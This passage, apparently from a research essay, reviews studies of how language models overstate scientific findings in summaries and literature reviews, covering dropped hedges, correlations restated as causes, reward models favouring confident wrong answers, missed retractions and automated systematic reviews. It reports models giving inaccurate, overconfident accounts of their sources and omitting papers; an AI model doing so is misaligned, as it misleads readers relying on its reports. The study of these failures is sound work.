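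Grawitch goes further and argues that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. An abstract is one of the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, authors interpret their results and often generalise much more freely than the models did. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation, so it will inevitably look biased when compared with an abstract. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely models keep to a text but did not settle when reasonable inference becomes exaggeration.

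This fairly describes what they measured, but the results for full-length articles weaken the argument from purpose. Those articles included discussion sections, and the odds of a broad conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles. The writers at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to make research useful to busy readers, and they did so without significantly broadening the claims.

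Peters and Chin-Yee defend fidelity to the text as the standard, arguing that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for broader conclusions. Its authors may have left those conclusions out because they lacked the evidence for them.

For literature reviews, fidelity seems the right standard, at least for any sentence that cites a study for what it found. Reviewers often should go further, since they read trials partly to learn about patients who weren't in them. But that inference is their own, and they can write, "These trials were in adults, but the drug probably works in older teenagers too." If they report it as a trial's finding, readers can't tell that it's an inference.

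### How people and models read generics

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether readers take "statins reduce" and "statins reduced" to mean much the same. They worded each of 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers as a present-tense generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The 432 participants each saw only one version of a given conclusion and rated how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was. The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

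On the five-point scale, participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points narrower than generics and hedged ones 0.30 points narrower, a modest difference. The past tense also raised the findings' credibility very slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14.

The groups also interpreted the same generics differently. The next table compares their ratings with those of laypeople, defined as anyone without a graduate degree.

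| Group | How widely generics apply | How credible they are |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may therefore mean a generic statement more narrowly than the public reads it. Both models rated generics as broader than laypeople did, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing a field's weaknesses matters more than having an advanced degree, but these groups were small.

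Putting conclusions in the past tense may do little to protect lay readers, who took such conclusions to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended past-tense summaries, but this finding is a reason not to rely on them alone. Readers of "The drug lowered blood pressure" still have to guess whose blood pressure it was, unless the summary adds details such as "in 60 men over eight weeks" (an invented result).

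The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of those who gave a preference, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the human participants.

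Peters and colleagues suggest that models may use so many generics in summaries because they overrate them. The ratings fit this idea but can't establish it, since the models did not summarise anything in the experiment. High ratings may be reasonable in some cases. DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing related research, and "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is supported by far more than one paper. The conclusions also appeared without context, and most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine.

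### The test at *Science*

The press office for *Science* and its sister journals had reason to care about scope, because reporters rely on its summaries of new papers. In December 2023 its writers, known as SciPak, began a year-long test of ChatGPT Plus on 64 papers. They asked for three summaries of each paper, with prompts ranging from a general request to one based on their own template. The writer who had already covered the paper then scored the summaries from one to five on how compelling and usable they were. Eisenstadt (2025) concludes in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

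The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, so they were not neutral judges. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025), Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, defends the decision not to blind the judging. Blind judging would have added to the team's workload, and a judge who had not read the paper might miss that a summary left out the sample size or that the subjects were mice. Both omissions hide the limits of a finding, and checking for a change of tense would not reveal them.

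Eisenstadt's main example of a bad summary was a headline ChatGPT wrote for a study of body mass index (BMI) and psychiatric disorders, "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". The researchers had found a correlation between higher BMI in childhood and schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. To catch the mistake, Eisenstadt would have had to read the study, including its methods, so using ChatGPT would have saved no time.

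Peters and Chin-Yee have no category for summaries that turn an association into a cause. If a summary changes "is associated with" to "increases", both phrases are in the present tense, so their method may record no change. If the tense changes too, they count the error only as a tense shift. In one of their examples, a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". A doctor might reasonably overlook the change of tense, but a patient could act on the change from association to cause. The overgeneralisation rates therefore include some harmless rewording and probably miss some serious errors.

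ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt thinks this is because a human author had already done the interpreting. When the team asked for one summary of two studies, ChatGPT could focus on only one. That limit is out of date, since deep research agents now combine dozens of papers, but someone who wants a new literature review still needs the kind of interpretation that human authors had already done in the existing ones.

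## Conclusions stated more confidently than the source

A summary can keep a finding's scope and still misstate how much certainty the researchers expressed. In the invented finding "A daily walk may improve sleep in adults over 60", the scope is adults over 60, and "may" signals uncertainty. Deleting "may" makes the claim more certain without changing its scope. Changing "adults over 60" to "people" is a separate error that broadens the claim.

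A summary that drops the researchers' "may" could be true and still misreport how certain they were. Expressed certainty also differs from calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The model's own confidence is irrelevant when it summarises a paper, because the reader wants to know how sure the researchers were.

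### "May", "suggests" and "is associated with"

| Wording | What the writer commits to |
|---|---|
| A daily walk is associated with better sleep. | People who walk daily sleep better, for whatever reason. |
| A daily walk may improve sleep. | Walking possibly causes better sleep. |
| Our results suggest that a daily walk improves sleep. | Walking causes better sleep, as far as this study can tell. |
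| A daily walk improves sleep. | Walking causes better sleep. |

"Is associated with" describes a correlation, and a researcher can be completely sure that walking and good sleep are correlated without knowing why. Perhaps people who sleep well have more energy for walks. Changing "is associated with better sleep" to "improves sleep" therefore adds a causal claim, and justifying it takes an experiment or some other way to rule out rival explanations. Changing "may improve" to "improves" only removes the doubt from a claim that was already causal. A larger trial of the same kind might justify that change.

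Research on exaggeration often uses a single scale to measure both dropped hedges and correlations restated as causes. The scale in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) starts with no stated relationship and moves up through correlation to conditional causal claims such as "X might cause Y". *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) uses similar categories, including direct causal claims, to classify headlines that models wrote for 1,000 abstracts containing spurious correlations. In a related headline test, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely of the models tested to present a correlation as a cause. A scale of this kind has no separate category for "may be associated with", so a summary could drop the "may" without changing its score.

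### The certainty-distortion study

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on certainty. Five models each paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their hedged wording. The models also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the radiology sentences in simpler language for patients.

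The study measures certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that are either more or less certain than the original. If 30 of 100 rewrites are more certain and 15 are less certain, upward distortion is 30%, downward distortion is 15%, and total distortion is 45%. In this example, the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. They showed it both texts without identifying the original and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They swapped the order and asked again. If both answers favored the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker answer, and if the answers favored different texts, they recorded a tie. One radiologist had written that the heart's outline "appears top normal in size". The judge scored the rewrite "The heart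 is a normal size" as clearly more certain.

The table shows the total distortion for each task.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
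| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

In the news task, models often replaced careful openings with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". They changed the tone even when asked only to paraphrase. In one source, for example, the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase changed "may be" to "is".

Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, in both science and radiology. Belem and colleagues describe this as the pattern for most models. Of the other two models, GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it on radiology. Llama was balanced on science and deflated certainty more often than it inflated it on radiology.

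A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become doubtful, so the researchers also compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but deflated that of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The difference in room therefore doesn't fully explain why models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it.

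The lower rates for radiology are harder to interpret. Belem and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar wording for general scientific claims because their training data included many of them, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient. But only the prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes models to replace "may be" with something else.

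Four of the five models are small, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The researchers ran larger models on two of the tasks. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 had a distortion rate of 55.7%, well below Haiku's, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version, at 46.1%. GPT-5.4 inflated certainty in only 15.1% of its news rewrites and deflated it in 31.0%, but it still mostly inflated certainty when paraphrasing radiology reports. All these models now have successors, which may not distort certainty in the same direction.

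The test closest to a literature review used 500 abstracts published in 2020. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarised its main finding in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. The imbalance is much larger than in the single-sentence tests, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has checked the matching and scoring of these abstracts against human readers' judgments.

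### How far readers agree

To validate the single-sentence judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and kept the answers of the 129 who passed the quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, so each pair got about 11 judgements. The participants often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was about 0.25.

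The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical participant's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicted the average reader's rating better than a single person would. But a single person's ratings are a weak predictor, and the judge's score for any one sentence is unreliable. In one pair, both versions contained the word "likely", yet the judge scored the rewrite as marginally more certain.

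Random errors by the judge would tend to raise the total, because any verdict except a tie counts as distortion. They would also make inflation look less dominant than it is, because they would go in both directions about equally. The lean towards greater certainty is therefore more trustworthy than the headline rates, as long as the judge is not itself biased in either direction.

An early version of the judge gives a rough estimate of this noise. On 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it rated the modified text as more certain in nine cases and less certain in four, a split that could easily be chance. The judge can therefore find a difference in about 13% of pairs when none was intended, and GPT-5.4 nano's rate for simplified radiology sentences was no higher than that.

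Most of the changes the judge found were also slight. Counting only verdicts of "clearly" more or less certain lowers the distortion rate in news rewriting from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

### Rewriting a rewrite

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output four more times, and compared all five versions with the original. Nearly all the distortion of scientific sentences appeared in the first version. For radiology sentences, inflation kept growing, rising another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth version, while deflation hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

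Hedges sometimes weakened gradually. For example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present". The radiology sentences had 4.84 hedging words and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. Only the radiology sentences kept getting worse, possibly because they had more hedges that could be lost, but the study did not test this explanation.

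The result matters for deep research agents, which often work from their own summaries. If agents behave like the models in the scientific test, the best place to check for overstated certainty is the first summary of each paper. However, real agents also condense and combine sources at each step, which the experiment did not include.

### The conflict over temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries, because they found fewer broad conclusions at that setting than at 0.7. A temperature of 0 is meant to produce greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes were towards greater certainty. This finding seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation.

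Both results could be right, because the studies measure different things. "The drug lowered blood pressure in these 60 men" is narrower than "The drug may lower blood pressure", but also more certain. If a lower temperature moved summaries from the second wording towards the first, Peters and Chin-Yee would record an improvement because the claim is narrower, while Belem and colleagues would record a distortion because it is more certain.

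The experiments also differed in other ways. Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of whole abstracts, only 400 of them at a temperature of 0, and had people classify the conclusions. Belem and colleagues tested newer models on single sentences and used an LLM judge. They compared against a temperature of 1, with the least likely words excluded, rather than 0.7. The instruction not to copy phrases may also have affected the results, since a model that has to replace "may" and always picks the most likely substitute could produce a stock phrase that sounds more confident.

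To settle the matter, researchers could have the same current models summarise and paraphrase the same abstracts at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Readers who did not know the settings would score every output for scope and certainty. For now, users have some reason to expect that setting the temperature to 0 will narrow a summary's conclusions, but no good reason to expect that it will keep the source's hedges.

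### Asking models to keep the hedges

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompts for scientific sentences, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

The instructions about meaning and hallucination did not correct the lean towards inflation. Adding the instruction about certainty roughly balanced inflation and deflation. This is useful, but a review that overstates ten findings and understates ten others still misreports twenty. Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise from the judge.

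The paraphrasing prompt still told the models not to copy the source's phrases, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could keep the source's verb. That seems the obvious thing to try for a literature review. Belem and colleagues suggest showing models examples of good rewrites, or generating several versions and having a checker reject any that change the certainty, but they tested neither.

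### Exaggeration in press releases and news

People also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues say that human writers inflate around 30% of findings in media coverage, citing Brechman and colleagues (2009), Sumner and colleagues (2016) and Wuehrl and colleagues (2024). These studies cover different material, including press releases about cancer genetics and health news more generally, so the 30% is a rough summary of exaggeration in the media, not a rate for one writer rewording one sentence.

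The scientific sentences came from a dataset that pairs each finding with a sentence from a real news story, so the models can be compared more closely with journalists. The same judge found a change of certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences, about half the rate for the best of the five models. But the journalists had not been asked to reword a particular sentence, and may have known more about the research than that sentence contained. The researchers also used only pairs that people had rated as closely matched in content, which probably removed some of the worst human distortions. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

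LLMs may be making the papers themselves sound more certain. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after LLMs came into wide use. Hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. The field's writing habits may have changed for other reasons, but if a model polished an abstract, even a faithful summary of it could sound more confident than the authors intended.

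In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In their experiment with human writers, heavy use of an LLM led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Declining to take a side is different from hedging a finding, but the result is a reason not to assume that models make all writing more confident.

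### Whether human ratings reward confident prose

In preference training, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chat model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If raters mark down hedged answers, the chat model will learn to hedge less. Peters and Chin-Yee offer this as a possible cause of broad conclusions, and Belem and colleagues list it among several possible causes of certainty distortion.

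Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined how models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families expressed confidence at each stage of training. The models used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" until they were trained on human ratings, after which emphatic phrases were more common.

The raters' own bias against hedging was small. In one reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%), so the raters did not favour emphasis. The reward model's scores differed much more, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

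This fits the certainty-distortion results fairly well, because deleting "may" turns a hedged claim into a plain statement, and readers seem to treat plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that led a standard ranking. All five significantly favoured wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers put that hedge before the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the model that Zhou and colleagues had examined, so the two studies are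 not entirely independent.

Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt. Zhou and colleagues did analyse some ratings of summaries, but the percentages above combine them with ratings of other kinds of text. A rater could reasonably prefer a direct answer about a capital city and still want a summary of a drug trial to keep the word "may". Raters can also distinguish polish from accuracy when asked about each. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those of five recent models. The raters found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent, but rated the human ones more faithful and preferred them overall.

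Training on ratings cannot be the whole explanation either. Developers presumably used it for GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 too, but GPT-5.4 mostly deflated certainty in news rewriting, and Llama did so in radiology. Length also plays a part, since shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But Belem and colleagues found that several models still inflated certainty in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. The models may also have learned the confident style of science journalism from newspapers in their training text, though this would not explain inflation in ordinary paraphrases.

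The researchers also tested whether models inflate the claims they believe, and found no meaningful relationship between belief and inflation. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Zahraei and colleagues that models soften or reverse claims they reject. The documents in that study included blatant falsehoods, while the scientific sentences here came from real papers and gave the models less to reject.

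Researchers could test the rating explanation directly by running the same rewriting tasks on one model before and after preference training. Zahraei and colleagues made this comparison for faithfulness with Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, so the necessary models already exist.

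## Reviews that overstate the evidence as a whole

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a daily breathing exercise for lowering blood pressure (an invented example). Seven trials had 60 participants each, and in each the exercise lowered systolic pressure, the upper number in a reading, by 8 points compared with a control group. The other three had 3,000 participants each and found no difference.

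An AI system might write, "Seven of the ten trials found that the exercise lowered blood pressure. Three found no effect." Someone who checked all ten papers would find both sentences and every citation correct. But readers would conclude that the exercise probably works, even though the three trials that found no effect included 9,000 of the 9,420 participants.

| Way of combining the trials | Result |
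|---|---|
| Count the positive trials | 7 out of 10 |
| Average the ten results equally | 5.6-point drop |
| Weight each result by the number of participants | 0.4-point drop |

The figure in the last row comes from multiplying each trial's result by its number of participants, adding up the products (7 × 60 × 8 = 3,360) and dividing by 9,420. The result, a drop of 0.4 points, is too small to matter to a patient.

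The weighted average in the table assumes that all ten trials estimate the same effect. Many reviewers prefer a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between trials and so gives small trials more weight. If participants' readings have a standard deviation of 12 points, a common version of that model puts the drop at 3.0 points, which is statistically significant. The reviewer therefore has to ask why the small trials differ from the large ones. Perhaps other small trials found nothing and nobody published them, in which case 0.4 is the better estimate.

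### Studies the review never mentions

Missing studies at random makes a review's average less precise but leaves it roughly right, while missing some results more often than others shifts the average. If the search missed the three large trials because their papers used the term "paced respiration" for the exercise, the review would include seven trials, all positive, and report an average drop of 8 points.

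Automated search has improved. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a deep research pipeline that reads a whole paper, searches for related work and then follows the bibliographies of what it finds. On a benchmark of 250 papers, recall rose from below 20% with a plain database search to above 80%. Recall is the share of the papers' own references that the system also found, and those reference lists can miss relevant work too. Following bibliographies could also reinforce any tendency among researchers to cite positive trials more than null ones, adding to the models' own bias toward prominent authors.

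A system can also leave out papers it already has. When Lahlou and colleagues gave Claude 31 papers to review, it omitted 11. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers, longer than it usually takes to draft a review from existing notes. The researchers suspect that the papers contained more text than the model could process at once.

### Confident abstracts

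When an AI system writes a review from abstracts, any confidence the abstracts add to the findings carries over into the review. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B read full articles from eight journals published by MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The model identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. It gave all three scores for 14,149 articles.

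In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. In the other six journals, which covered subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the claims were weakest in the discussion, where authors usually set out rival explanations and limitations.

Thelwall did not compare the scores with human ratings, arguing that an LLM's reading is what matters because the LLM will report the text to users. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people would also find the abstracts more confident. The model rated all three sections in one reply with the whole article in front of it, so it may have scored the discussions as cautious because discussions usually are. A more direct test would compare a model's summaries of the same papers from the abstract alone and from the full text. Using the full text would probably not solve the problem by itself,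 since Peters and Chin-Yee found that models broadened the conclusions of full-length articles too.

Authors sometimes claim more in an abstract than their results show, and a faithful summary then repeats the exaggeration. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect this. Eight models compared 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with the evidence in the rest of each paper, including figures and tables. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the peer reviewers' comments.

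To test what affects the scores, the researchers reworded a claim but kept the evidence the same. The claim came from a paper on how embeddings, the numbers that represent sentences inside a model, change during training. A version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while one that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments and plots but no proof.

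Models supplied both the training labels and the standard for judging success. The best trained version reached a concordance of 0.58 with the average of the models' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the figure mostly measures how well one model imitates eight others. Two human experts checked only 30 claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was fairly good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62), but the researchers had chosen claims from across the whole range of scores, which makes agreement easier. The system could help authors find sentences to reconsider, but it would be unreliable for estimating how often machine-learning papers exaggerate.

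### Counting studies without appraising them

Reviewers appraise studies to decide how much weight to give each one. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given the same studies as expert reviewers would reach the same conclusions. The researchers wrote 284 questions based on 100 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous health care reviews. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

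The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched 62.4% of the experts' conclusions. The models did worst when the experts had judged the effect uncertain, often choosing a definite answer instead. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the experts' conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. Prompting the models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence did not remove this pattern.

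The 92% and 41% figures are partly circular, because the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to determine what each study showed on its own. If it misread a trial, it would probably record the trial as disagreeing with the experts and then get the whole question wrong for the same reason. For about two thirds of the studies, the models had only the abstract, though the researchers dropped questions that could not be answered from the available text. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

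### Retracted papers

A review might also include an eleventh breathing trial, with 3,000 participants and an 8-point drop, which its journal later retracted because someone had invented the data. Including it would raise the weighted average from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

Models without web access seldom recognise retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models answered that 82% to 88% of these articles had not been retracted. They wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of their answers on valid articles. The prompt may have contributed to the misses, because it told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and they often answered, correctly, that the text gave no sign of a retraction.

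Tools that can search the web also miss retractions. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Two questions asked about the article's topic, one asked for a summary, and two asked about the retraction itself. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed to researchers, did not answer all five correctly for any article.

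The topic questions most resemble a literature review, since few users would think to ask about retractions. In answering them, Microsoft Copilot included a retracted article without a warning for two of the 15 articles, and SciSpace did so for eight. Ten of the 15 were the most-cited retracted articles on record, which a search is more likely to find than less-cited ones.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, report a higher figure, with ChatGPT-4o drawing on retracted stem-cell papers in 74 of 93 answers. But naming the retracted paper was the correct answer, because each question quoted its conclusion and asked which study had reached it. It is still worrying that the model did not mention the retraction in more than a third of those 74 answers.

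That result was still better than the one described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or publicly questioned articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems.

A tool could check every paper against a database of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's, before citing it. Some tools already warn users. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay asked eight academic tools a question based on a well-known retracted paper about mentoring. Elicit's paper search, Ai2 Scholar QA and several deep research tools flagged the retraction.

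### One review in six versions

Lahlou and colleagues' six versions of a review show how the same model can play down a dispute in one draft and exaggerate it in another. Claude wrote Review A from the papers it had rated most relevant and Review B from papers the researchers chose. The researchers then edited B into Review C. After they discussed the results with Claude, it produced further versions, including E and F.

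In Review A, Claude treated rival theories of how food systems change as additions to the dominant theory. Its sources lacked work on power and the Global South, so it called for future research on both, although Review B covered a good deal of existing work on them.

Review B, by contrast, listed criticisms of the dominant theory without explaining the theory. The researchers suspect that Claude decides how much space to give an idea by how much of the collection discusses it, regardless of the idea's importance. If so, Claude made much the same mistake as a reviewer who counts trials without weighing their evidence.

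A review can also mislead with accurate figures. In Review B, Claude correctly reported that nature conservation provides less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and took this as a reason to doubt that market-based change is viable. The cited paper used the figures to show that subsidies had been essential to sustaining the farmers' conservation work.

When the first author asked Claude to improve Reviews B and C, it focused on their critical remarks. One draft suggested that real change might require land occupations and food riots. Review E, a shorter synthesis, was still more critical than the author wanted, so the author asked Claude to tone it down, and Claude wrote the much milder Review F. A reader who saw only E or F could not have known that the difference in tone came from a single request.

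The comparison covers one topic, and the researchers were judging their own edits. They were not neutral editors, since Review C contains a "transformation paradox" that the first author had invented and that does not appear in the literature under review. The two people who rated the papers' relevance agreed only fairly well (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a different team might have written a very different Review C. The study is therefore better evidence that one collection of papers can yield many plausible reviews than that human editing produces the right one.

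### Automated systematic reviews, stage by stage

A systematic review's protocol limits this freedom. Developers now automate many of the steps it sets out. The boldest claims concern otto-SR, a system that Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, described as covering everything from the initial search to the analysis. In the table, sensitivity is the share of relevant records that the screener kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it discarded.

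| Stage | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Appraisal of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 with the reference ratings | – |

The human sensitivity looks low for screeners working in pairs. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarizes three earlier studies in which single reviewers caught between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs missed at most about 1%. The reviews may have differed in difficulty, but otto-SR's lead over human screeners depends heavily on which screeners it is compared with.

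Other models have had mixed results at screening. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best combinations of model and prompt kept 76% to 100% of the relevant records across 23 Cochrane reviews, but more than 90% of what they kept was irrelevant. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant studies at the title and abstract stage, while Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%.

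*Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a review of AI in health economics, lists studies with sensitivities from 42% to 96% and concludes that performance varies more between reviews than between models. A tool that did well on one topic may therefore do poorly on the next, so a team has to test it on a sample of its own records.

An extraction accuracy of 93.1% means that about one value in 14 is wrong, and how much that matters depends on which value it is. If a system recorded an 8-point drop for one of the large breathing trials, the weighted average would go from 0.4 to 2.9 points. Recording no effect for one of the small positive trials would hardly change the average.

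When otto-SR appraised studies, its agreement with the reference ratings, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.98 on the scale for randomised trials and 0.74 on the scale for diagnostic test studies. AC2 gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, and it can be high when most studies receive the same rating. The system can therefore score highly and still miss the few badly flawed studies. A paper quoted in HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026) concludes that AI is reliable on the objective parts of such appraisals but limited in "interpretive, context-dependent judgements".

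Cao's team also used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao reports that the system did the equivalent of about 12 work-years in two days, and calls this "superhuman performance".

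The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* makes more modest claims. It lists screening, extraction and appraisal as the automated tasks, but not search, and states that people verified the outputs behind the new analyses. The two days may not include that checking.

*Nature* reported on the system in June 2025 under a headline warning that "sceptics urge caution" (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). No independent team appears to have reproduced the results. Doing so would be hard because the developers had not publicly released the tool as of 2026, according to *Otto-SR*, a librarian's guide on UBC Wiki. The guide also lists the underlying models as GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, so a version with current models might do better.

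Cochrane has designed a test of such tools. It received 48 submissions and shortlisted nine tools, including otto-SR, but ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest. Gartlehner describes the plan in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* and discloses that RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge. Review teams will update 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews, completing tasks by conventional, semi-automated and fully automated methods. Cochrane will drop a tool if its screening sensitivity falls below 80%, or if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain errors serious enough to cause wrong conclusions. The researchers will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results stay the same.

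### Whether automation reduces bias

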